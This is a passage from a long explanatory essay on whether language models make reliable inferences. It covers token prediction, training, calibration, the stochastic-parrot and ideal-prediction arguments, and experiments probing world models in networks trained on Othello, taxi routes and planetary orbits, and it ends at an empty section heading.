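# Can word-prediction models make reliable inferences about the world?

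## What does a word-prediction model do, and what is a reliable inference?

A large language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers) that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The basic idea goes back to around 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon studied a game in which a player guesses a hidden passage letter by letter. People now use language models to write software, summarise research and answer medical questions.

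Researchers disagree, often sharply, about whether word-prediction models draw conclusions about the world or only produce text that resembles conclusions. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) attribute part of this disagreement to authors using words such as "reasoning" in different senses.

### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

The pieces of text are tokens, each a word or part of a word. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while words in other languages are split more. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook on language models, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

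Jurafsky and Martin show how a network predicts the next token after "So long and thanks for", using a pretend vocabulary of four tokens to keep the arithmetic small. The network produces a raw score for each token: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A real model does the same for many thousands of tokens.

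The software around the model then picks one token. If it always takes the most probable one, the same input always gives the same output, and the text tends to be dull and repetitive. So the usual method is sampling, a random draw that picks "all" about 44 times in 100. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "So long and thanks for all", the token "the" has a probability of 0.77.

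A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. It divides the raw scores before softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 gives each of the four tokens a probability of about a quarter.

Two people who ask the same model the same question can therefore get different answers, and one good answer shows only that the model can produce it. A bad token sampled early also affects the rest of the answer, because the model predicts every later token from text that includes it.

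### How training sets the probabilities

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous collection of text and compare its probabilities at each position with the token that actually follows. The penalty, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss is 0.82 if the passage above really continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the model's changeable numbers, or parameters, in the direction that lowers the average loss. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

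Because the loss is logarithmic, its average is lowest when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that after some phrase one word follows 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that overstates the more common word, at 0.9 and 0.1, has an average loss of 0.76. But these are frequencies of text, and the loss doesn't measure whether the text is true. A falsehood will get a high probability in contexts where people often write it. Jurafsky and Martin give the milder example of a model that is trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" and may come to associate professors with men.

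Still, a good deal of knowledge helps a model predict the next word. Completing "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" requires a fact about literature. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires either arithmetic or a memory of the sentence, and the correct completion does not show which the model used. Jurafsky and Martin conclude that models gain knowledge of language and the world simply by learning to predict words. Whether low loss also requires an internal model of the world is a separate dispute.

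### What post-training adds

A network fresh from pretraining continues text, and a sensible continuation may not do what the user wants. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, reprint two such failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Told to translate "The small dog" into French, it produced "The small dog crossed the road."

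Developers correct this in post-training, which is all the training after the first stage. They usually begin by training the model on a large set of instructions, each paired with a good response. The loss is the same as in the first stage, and only the text differs.

Developers can also train a language model using human ratings. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In a pair about garlic as a cold remedy, the preferred answer was "It can be helpful against colds, but may make you stink", while the rejected answer suggested that garlic might be one of the best natural antibiotics. A separate model learns to predict such choices, and developers use its scores to adjust the language model. This trains the language model to produce answers that people like, which can still be wrong.

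Models can also be trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a checker compares each result with the known answer (or runs the code, if the task was to write code), and training makes the successful sequences of tokens more probable. Because the reward depends on the result, no human text has to contain the solution. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this training is used mainly in mathematics, code and science. It produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the final answer. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early example.

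Many products also connect the model to tools. When the model generates a request for a web search or a calculation, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The next tokens then depend on information that may not have been in the training data.

"Word prediction" therefore describes the first stage of training and the form of the output, but it leaves out much of what shaped a current model. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, because pretraining minimises error on the next token. This argument leaves out post-training and treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does, which is a bit like concluding from natural selection that human brains only handle reproduction.

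This seems right, but it only rebuts a bad argument. It isn't evidence that any particular model reasons, which would have to come from studying the trained model.

### What counts as an inference

Inference is drawing a conclusion from evidence or premises. One kind is deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. For example, if a museum closes every Monday and today is Monday, the museum is closed today. Another kind is generalising from cases. A commuter whose bus has been late on nine mornings out of ten has good grounds to conclude that it usually runs late, but she could still be wrong if the timetable changes.

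When the lights and the fridge go off together while the neighbours' windows stay lit, the likely cause is a tripped fuse. This is inference to a cause, and it implies what would happen if someone acted, in this case that resetting the switch should bring the power back. Forecasting assigns a probability to something that has not happened yet, such as an 80% chance of rain by evening when dark clouds are building.

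These kinds of inference need different checks. A reader can verify the museum argument from the text alone, and the householder can try the switch. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable. One dry evening does not refute the 80% forecast, since a good forecaster should miss a fifth of the time at that level. There is no obvious reason why a model that does well at one kind of inference should do well at the others.

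Some philosophers think inference requires more than reaching a conclusion that fits the evidence. On Paul Boghossian's account, a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support the conclusion. This seems to require beliefs, so if language models have none, they can't make inferences in this sense, however well they do on tests.

Other accounts focus on the process instead. Millière and Buckner use the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between steps that depend on particular content and procedures that work the same way for any subject. A learned habit of producing "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" is an example of the first. The museum argument is an example of the second, because it works just as well for a bakery that closes on Tuesdays. Much of the experimental dispute about language models concerns this difference. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer can mostly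 ignore the question of belief, but this difference matters because a habit tied to particular content is likely to fail when the content changes.

### What "reliable" means

Reliability is the probability of acceptable performance over a stated range of tasks and conditions. The sentence "The model can reason" is neither true nor false as it stands, because it is missing the tasks, conditions and success rate, and it is often unclear which model the speaker means.

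In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and decoding means moving each one back. The rule is the same for every message, but language models apply it more accurately to some messages than to others. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden message was a probable sequence of words, and 13% when it was an improbable one. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, ran the test on the preview version of o1, which correctly decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable.

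If a model must decode shift ciphers with 90% accuracy, GPT-4 fails on both ordinary English and strange strings of words, while o1-preview passes on ordinary English and fails on the strange strings. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding components that run computer code, which could change these results because a few lines of code can decode a shift cipher without error. The result also depends on whether a model must succeed at least once in several attempts, which pass@k measures, or every time, which pass^k measures. Both models are now old, and their scores don't show how well current systems perform. But a claim about a current system can also be checked only if it specifies the model, the tasks, the conditions and the required success rate.

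### Scoring the answers and the confidence

Accuracy is the share of tasks that a model answers correctly on a single attempt. A user cannot tell from accuracy which answers to trust, so they also need some statement of confidence with each answer.

That confidence has two properties that are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

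The Brier score combines them in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens (or the answer is right) and 0 if not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Consider three imaginary systems that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

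| System | Confidence in its 70 right answers | Confidence in its 30 wrong answers | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 70% | 0.210 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 70% | 0.115 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.99 | 70% | 0.294 |

System A has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Its confidence figure matches its accuracy but doesn't help a user find the 30 errors. System B has poor calibration, since its answers at 0.60 are always wrong, but a user could remove every error by discarding answers below 0.75. System C scores worse than a system that assigns 0.5 to every answer. A table of accuracy alone would show no difference among the three.

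Like the training loss, the Brier score is lowest on average when a forecast matches the true probability. If rain follows 80% of the time, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.16 on average and a forecast of 1 scores 0.20. Pretraining pushes a model's token probabilities towards real frequencies, so they may seem to be a direct measure of its confidence.

A word-prediction model assigns probabilities to wordings, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" split the probability even though they state the same fact. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street (2025) that the gap between the probability of a string and confidence in a proposition is intractable. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number doesn't fully avoid this problem, because the number is also sampled text.

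### Three positions

With these definitions, experiments can provide evidence about the dispute. One position is that language models produce fluent text without inference, by matching and recombining patterns from their training data. Another is that training on prediction has taught them to make real inferences, including in cases that were not in their training data. A third is that their ability to infer is partial and depends on how close a problem is to the training data.

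Word-prediction models do more than copy stored text. Millière and Buckner accept that models memorise some passages word for word, but they also point to evidence that models produce text absent from the training data. This evidence counts against the crudest version of the view that models make no inferences. The more serious version, that they only match patterns, is harder to test.

In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) defends the view that word-prediction models make real inferences, by a deliberately modest standard. A model must regularly make reasonably good inferences across many of the areas in which people reason, and must do so by more than memorisation or something close to it. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o in August 2024 what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. The model's answer was that the roll would start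 to roll towards the lower side.

The answer is sensible, and the question probably appears in no book. But the answer is right only if the roll lies on its side, which the question did not specify. Rothschild does not offer the exchange as experimental evidence, and he grants that the models of the time were weak at careful logic, mathematics and long arguments.

The case for partial inference comes from results like the cipher. McCoy and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, and it correctly returned 622.4. When they asked it to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it returned 457.6 instead of 490.2. The two calculations are about equally hard, but the first is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which is very common on the web.

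Some dependence on familiar content would not by itself distinguish models from people. People are also more likely to accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion believable, and Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which language models show a similar bias. By 2026 they could also cite models that solve competition problems requiring full mathematical proofs, but they still judged the evidence on robust reasoning "somewhat mixed".

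A high score can also hide a model's dependence on how common a task is. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions of the same task, such as sorting words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tests were too easy to show a difference, so they made the sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i". Accuracy was then much lower for reverse alphabetical order than for alphabetical order.

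## Does learning to predict text produce a model of the world?

A world model is an internal representation of a domain's states and rules that a system uses to make predictions and handle new tasks. Someone who can follow a chess game just from hearing the moves, keeping track of where the pieces stand and what each can do, has a world model of chess. If language models learn something similar from text, their inferences should often be correct even in situations the text never described. A model that learned a large stock of shortcuts instead could do equally well on familiar questions but fail on unfamiliar ones.

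Most of the useful evidence on this question comes from experiments on small networks. People have also argued from first principles for both yes and no, but neither argument quite works.

### The argument from form

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. The octopus manages small talk, but then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't give a useful reply because it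 doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In pretraining, a language model receives only the form of language, which is to say strings of text.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone does not fix that relation.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

The slogan for this view, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). A stochastic parrot (stochastic means involving chance) produces text by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" it has observed, without reference to meaning. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan makes a related claim, summarised in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (Van Dijk, 2025). He argues that someone who asks a model to complete "The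 capital city of the Netherlands is" is really asking which word is most likely to come next, given the statistics of the training data, so the reply "Amsterdam" doesn't show that the model knows any geography.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. *Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and the speaker's communicative intent. The conclusion follows fairly directly from that definition, but it rules out less than it seems to. A system that has only had contact with text could still learn how the things described in text relate to each other. For example, it could learn that if one town is north of a second and the second is north of a third, the first is north of the third. The argument about the museum that closes on Mondays doesn't require any experience of museums either. Van Dijk similarly replies to Shanahan that networks trained to predict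 words also come to represent grammatical structure and relations between concepts, without being trained to. This can be true whether or not they "really" understand anything.

Some critics reject this definition of meaning. *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, an essay against the parrot view, objects that the view's whole case depends on it. *Mapping Latent Spaces*, an essay from the humanities, points out that historians find meaning in nursery rhymes and folktale motifs that never had a single author with a clear purpose. Reliability depends on whether a system trained on text will fail in new situations, as the octopus story predicts, and probably not on who is right about the word "meaning". The prediction could be true, but it needs testing, because the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a language model's training text includes a great deal about bears and sticks.

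### The argument from ideal prediction

The opposing argument starts from where text comes from. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of a transcript in which a student questions a physics professor. The professor thinks in silence and then answers. The argument can be set out like this:

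1. The world and the people in it produce text, so the next words often depend on facts and thoughts that the text does not contain.
2. The professor's answer to a new question depends on the professor's reasoning about physics.
3. A system that can predict the answer the first time it appears must be able to do reasoning at least as good.
4. So a system that predicts text well enough can reason about physics.

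The gap in the argument is the phrase "well enough". The argument describes an ideal predictor, but pretraining only pushes a network toward lower average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on working out the physics. A network that can't do the physics gives that token a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.61, and a network that can gives it 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Averaged over the thousand tokens, the difference is less than 0.004. Training on trillions of tokens may still pick up this difference. It will also pick up anything else that lowers the loss, such as the professor's favourite phrases or the usual answer to similar questions, and those are probably easier to learn.

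A program can predict perfectly without a model of the world if that world is small enough. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe board by looking up the moves in a stored table. Nobody could store such a table for all text, so the argument that perfect text prediction would require a world model has some force. But a program could also rely on partial shortcuts, without having either a full table or a full model.

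Post-training somewhat strengthens the argument, because reinforcement learning directly rewards correct answers to physics problems, no matter how rare such problems are in ordinary text. But it gives the same reward to a shortcut that reaches the correct answer.

### A view in between

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, reject both extremes (AGI is artificial general intelligence). They think that language models extrapolate from patterns in their training data, and that the prompt determines which patterns they extrapolate from. Their main example is this prompt:

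1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =

From two examples, a model trained only on prediction picks up that the task is to add the numbers and then add one more, so it answers 12 when the numbers sum to 11. A comment under the essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out that Bender and Koller had said no pure language model could complete even "Three plus five equals".

Tayyar Madabushi and his co-authors take the example as proof that models do not simply produce the most likely next token, which they take to be 11 after "8 + 3 =". This seems wrong as stated, because a model predicts from the whole prompt, and 12 may well be the most likely token after two sums whose answers are each one too high. A better conclusion is that finding the most likely next token can require working out a rule.

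Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argue that a model looks like a parrot when the task is very close to its training data and like a reasoner when the prompt points it to the right patterns. When the prompt fails to do this, or the patterns are missing, the model hallucinates. They describe the limit using a distinction from education research. A student who has learned about verbs can explain what a verb is and pick out familiar ones, while a linguist can work out the parts of speech in an undescribed language. They argue that language models can do what the student does but not what the linguist does.

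Their evidence for that limit comes largely from GPT-4 and older models, so it is weak evidence about current ones. The view also makes few predictions until someone specifies how far from its training data a model can extrapolate, because almost any success can count as extrapolation from something in trillions of tokens. They acknowledge a version of this problem when they say that nobody can test for the linguist's ability without first ruling out memory and extrapolation from the prompt.

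### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues looked directly for a world model in a small network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move has to trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs then change colour. The researchers wrote each game as a list of moves, with one token for each square, and trained the network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost every time.

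Whether a move is legal depends on where all the discs are, so the researchers tested whether the network tracked their positions. They trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the moves) whether a given square was empty, black or white. The probe succeeded on most squares. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that even a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, works well if it labels discs as belonging to the player to move or the opponent, instead of as black or white.

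The researchers then changed the network's activations partway through the computation so that the probe would read a different disc on one square. The predicted moves changed to fit the board with that change, although the list of moves in the input was the same.

This is good evidence against the view that prediction can only teach surface statistics. But Li and colleagues, three of whom took part in the original experiment, now describe Othello-GPT as having an internal representation of the board and also relying on a variety of brittle heuristics.

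### Why finding information is not enough

The editing experiment mattered because a successful probe does not, on its own, show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Suppose a network's activations fall into two blocks, the first contains the state of the board, and the later layers use only the second. A probe on all the activations will find the board state, but erasing it would not change any predictions. This is plausible because a linear probe can combine hundreds of activations, and some combination may well track a simple fact about the world even if the network never uses it.

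Information can also be in the activations because it was in the input. Counts of which words occur near each other contain rough information about social and geographical relations. Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2023 that a language model's activations encode where cities are, but further evidence is needed to show that the model computed this rather than passed it along. A similar problem arises with moving objects, because a theorem by Floris Takens implies that a long enough series of measurements of one quantity usually contains the full state of the system that produced it.

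Li and colleagues therefore add conditions to the idea of a readable state. The world model must be learned, meaning that an equally simple function could not read it from the input, and emergent, meaning that it doesn't just restate the output. It is causal if it also affects the output. Their example of a causal model is a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit in it tracked whether the reviewer was happy with the product. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers fixed that unit at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one.

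Even a causal world model may be local, meaning it works only for some inputs. Editing Othello-GPT showed that its internal board affects its choice of moves in ordinary games, but not that the network would use the board for anything else.

### Taxi routes through New York

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a network's behaviour instead of its activations in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained the network on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. Given a start and a destination, it almost always produced valid directions.

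They then worked out what street map the directions implied. Two routes that end at the same junction, with the same destination ahead, should leave a driver with the same options, but the network often treated them as if they had ended in different places. The map that best fitted its behaviour contained streets that do not exist, some running over others. When the researchers forced the network to take detours, which a driver with a map could handle, its directions became much worse. It seems to have depended on staying close to the kind of route it had seen.

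A test on ordinary trips would not have revealed any of this. The taxi network is old now and was not a general language model, but the experiment shows that a network can give correct directions without having a correct map.

### The inductive bias probe

A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examined how a trained network learns something new from very little data. A foundation model is a network trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. A few examples don't determine the answers to the remaining cases, so any learner has to fill in the gaps. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill them in one way rather than another. A network that has learned a world model should fill them in using the states of that world.

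A counter starts on square 1 of a row of five squares. The token R moves it one square right, and L moves it one square left. The sequences "R" and "R R L" both leave it on square 2, and "R R" leaves it on square 3. The researchers first train a network to predict the next token in long sequences of such moves. Then they create many small datasets. For each one, they randomly label every square 0 or 1, pick some sequences, and give each sequence the label of the square where it ends. They fit a fresh copy of the trained network to each dataset and collect its predictions for sequences outside that dataset.

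Two scores summarise the predictions. The first measures whether the network respects state, by treating inputs alike when they lead to the same state:

R-IB = E[ 1{m(x) = m(x′)} | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

The other measures whether it distinguishes state, by treating inputs differently when they lead to different states:

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1{m(x) = m(x′)} | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

Here x and x′ are two inputs, φ(x) is the state that x leads to, and m(x) is the fitted network's prediction for x. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all the small datasets and over the pairs of inputs that meet the condition after the bar.

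Suppose that four datasets give these predictions:

| Dataset | "R" (square 2) | "R R L" (square 2) | "R R" (square 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two sequences that end on square 2 get the same prediction in three of the four datasets, so R-IB is 0.75. Comparing each of them with "R R" across the four datasets gives eight comparisons, five of which match, so D-IB is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. A network that tracked the counter perfectly would have predicted 1 for "R R L" in the first dataset. Its R-IB would be 1 and its D-IB 0.5, because two squares with random labels have the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are needed because a network that always predicts 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

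With five squares, every network tested made only legal moves, but a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) had a rescaled R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68. Older designs that process a sequence one step at a time did better. On Othello, a transformer that had learned to play legal moves had a rescaled R-IB of 0.70 and a D-IB of 0.62. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures the training had not helped.

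Vafa and colleagues also found that the networks tended to treat different Othello boards alike when they allowed exactly the same moves. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often got the discs wrong but drew an arrangement that allowed the right moves. This makes sense because the original training task never required the network to distinguish such boards.

Training on Othello moves still taught the transformer something useful about the position, even though it did not use the board as the basis for every new task. In the same study, the transformer with this training learned to identify which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the one without it.

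### Planets without Newton

The best-known experiment in the study concerns planets. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, a force that also acts on other objects. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned the force behind them.

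Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, wrote the positions of the planets as sequences of tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On systems it had never seen, the model's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from guessing that the planet would stay where it was.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These are continuous quantities, so the researchers used a more general version of the probe. They fitted the network to 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the state, and compared its predictions with those of a model that had direct access to the state. The network often made similar predictions for systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in nearly the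 same state.

They also trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance divides the force by four. The researchers made the task fairly easy by revealing the force at two moments in every test system. Since the masses in a system do not change, only the distance remained to be taken into account.

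Finally, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to see what law the network's predictions followed. They ran it on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), where ∝ means "is proportional to". In this formula, the force does not depend on distance. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

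These formulas are probably not what the network computes, since a search of this kind returns some formula for almost any set of numbers. But the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the researchers tested a very simple method that was given the true states and copied the answers from the two most similar cases. Its failure to recover the law from the network's predictions therefore indicates that they did not follow it.

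### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the orbit network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. A network starts training with no information about how tokens are related, so it has to learn the order of the bins from the data, even that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

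Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned only a rough map of positions. The best linear reading of a coordinate from its tokens had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. A circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds of points. A network without accurate positions can't compute the accurate distances it needs to calculate gravity. In a simpler test, keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins required slightly more than twice the data.

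They then changed three things. They gave the network coordinates as continuous numbers, so it no longer had to learn a map. But this let small errors build up from step to step until planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of training data they tried.

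Even then, the network did not learn Newton's force. With the last 100 positions available, its activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). It seems to have worked like Kepler, by fitting a curve to past positions and extending it. The last change limited the network to the two most recent positions. Its activations then encoded the force with an R² of about 0.999, and the ellipse less well.

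This restores support for the claim that a transformer trained on prediction can learn to represent a physical quantity it was never explicitly given. Vafa and colleagues' negative result came partly from the use of bins, so citing it as a limit on transformers in general would be a mistake.

Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two. A scientist looking for an unknown law would not know which window to choose. The longer window also gave more accurate predictions, so in this experiment, training for better prediction favours Kepler's model over Newton's. This is a problem for the argument from ideal prediction, which depends on better prediction leading to a better grasp of the underlying causes.

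There are also reasons to be careful about the positive result. The evidence that the network represents forces comes from linear probes, which don't show whether the network uses the forces. A planet's acceleration is approximately its next position, minus twice its current position, plus its previous one, all divided by the square of the time step. A linear probe can therefore read something close to the force from any network that holds the last two positions and a good prediction of the next. Liu and colleagues also gave the sun the same mass in every system. In the original experiment the mass varied, so two positions would not be enough to determine the force, and the recipe would need changes to solve the original problem.

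### Facts that follow from other facts

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, study a simpler kind of failure. Each of their artificial worlds has 1,024 states and a few actions that lead from one state to another. In one world, "left" always undoes "right". A network that has learned this rule and seen that "left" leads from state 1 to state 2 has enough information to infer that "right" leads from 2 to 1. Detkov and Thomson left out 5% of the steps, all of which followed from the rest in this way.

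Networks trained to predict each next state got every step they had seen right, but did no better than chance on steps missing from the training data. Making the networks larger or training them for longer did not help. The researchers also trained networks on the same data with the intermediate states hidden, so that a network saw the starting state and two actions and had to predict where the actions led. This raised accuracy on the missing steps to an average of 96% for three kinds of rule, including the one about undoing.

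Even with this improvement, no version of the training taught the networks that repeating some actions three, four or five times leads back to the start. In another experiment, the researchers sorted the missing steps by how many rounds of inference they required. Accuracy was 95% for one round, 49% for two, 15% for three and 5% for four. Training on longer chains of actions helped. With chains of four, accuracy on steps that needed two rounds rose to 95%.

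Detkov and Thomson repeated the comparison with pretrained language models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters, which they trained further on family relations and lines of succession among people with invented names. Models trained on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" got about 1% of the implied facts right. Models trained on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" got 73% right for grandparents and 45% for predecessors and successors. Neither group could infer who someone's child was from sentences about parents.

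The 73% somewhat overstates the models' ability, because "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" comes close to stating the answer. When the researchers removed such hints in one of the artificial worlds, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%. The models also had to answer from memory. The task is easier when both facts are in the prompt, but this experiment did not test how well models do in that case.

### How much small networks say about large ones

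The experiments on taxis, planets and artificial worlds show that a network can predict almost perfectly without a world model that it can use for other tasks. Good prediction is therefore not enough to show that a network has such a model, whatever the network's size. But the experiments do not show that the most capable language models lack world models.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 3,700 times as many parameters as the orbit network, but other differences probably matter more. The orbit network's training data contained only coordinates. Large language models' training data includes physics textbooks that state Newton's law and thousands of problems that apply it, and developers then train the models on problems with checkable answers. The models can also write out the formula before they use it. The orbit network could therefore easily fail to discover a law that a chat model can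 recall.

A model that can recall a law may still fail to use it. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this with three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt gave 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with a number for 10 of them, and asked for the remaining numbers. The numbers were the strength of the gravitational force, but the prompt did not say so. Because the masses were fixed, a model that guessed this could have worked out the constant from one example and applied the inverse-square rule to every other position. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models now have successors, so the results are only a reason to check current models.

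Studies that use language models as simulators give more encouraging results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict what happens next in five text-based environments, such as a household where a character moves objects around, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real outcome exactly. In the household, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 65% of the time without examples and 77% with three. Two much smaller open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, reached over 99% after training on tens of thousands of recorded episodes. Their accuracy was lower in more open settings, such as a simulated online shop, where it was 77% to 79%.

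High accuracy on single steps should not be very reassuring after the taxi experiment, but the researchers also tested longer sequences. They let other AI systems act inside the simulation for many steps, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In the household, the replayed actions succeeded about 96% as often as actions those systems chose while working directly in the real environment. In the shop, the figure was 67% for one of the two models and 76% for the other. So a language model can learn a fairly dependable simulation of a small world with fixed rules, at least for the kinds of behaviour its training covered.

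These mixed results fit a speculation by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg that local world models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. If they are right, a language model could model household objects well and orbits poorly, and success in one area would be weak evidence of success in another. The inductive bias probe could help map these differences, but it requires fitting a model to many small datasets. Vafa and colleagues could not do this with the chat models, because the companies that own them don't release them for such work and the cost would be high. For those models, researchers mostly have to change the questions and check whether the answers are still correct.

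## How do researchers tell reasoning from recall?

Suppose a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call then costs $31. If a language model gives this answer, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked it out, recalled it from the same question in its training data, or used a routine learned from many similar questions about calls with two prices.

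Researchers tell reasoning from recall by changing the question. If the prices change, a model that only stored the answer "$31" will fail. If the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $24, and a model with a routine for exactly two prices will probably get it wrong. A model that works out the cost should get both right. The experiment is called a perturbation test when the change should make no difference to a competent reasoner.

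A model can also fail a changed question because the wording is confusing or because it runs out of space to write the answer. Many disputes about these tests are over whether problems like these caused the failure.

### Changed names, numbers and details

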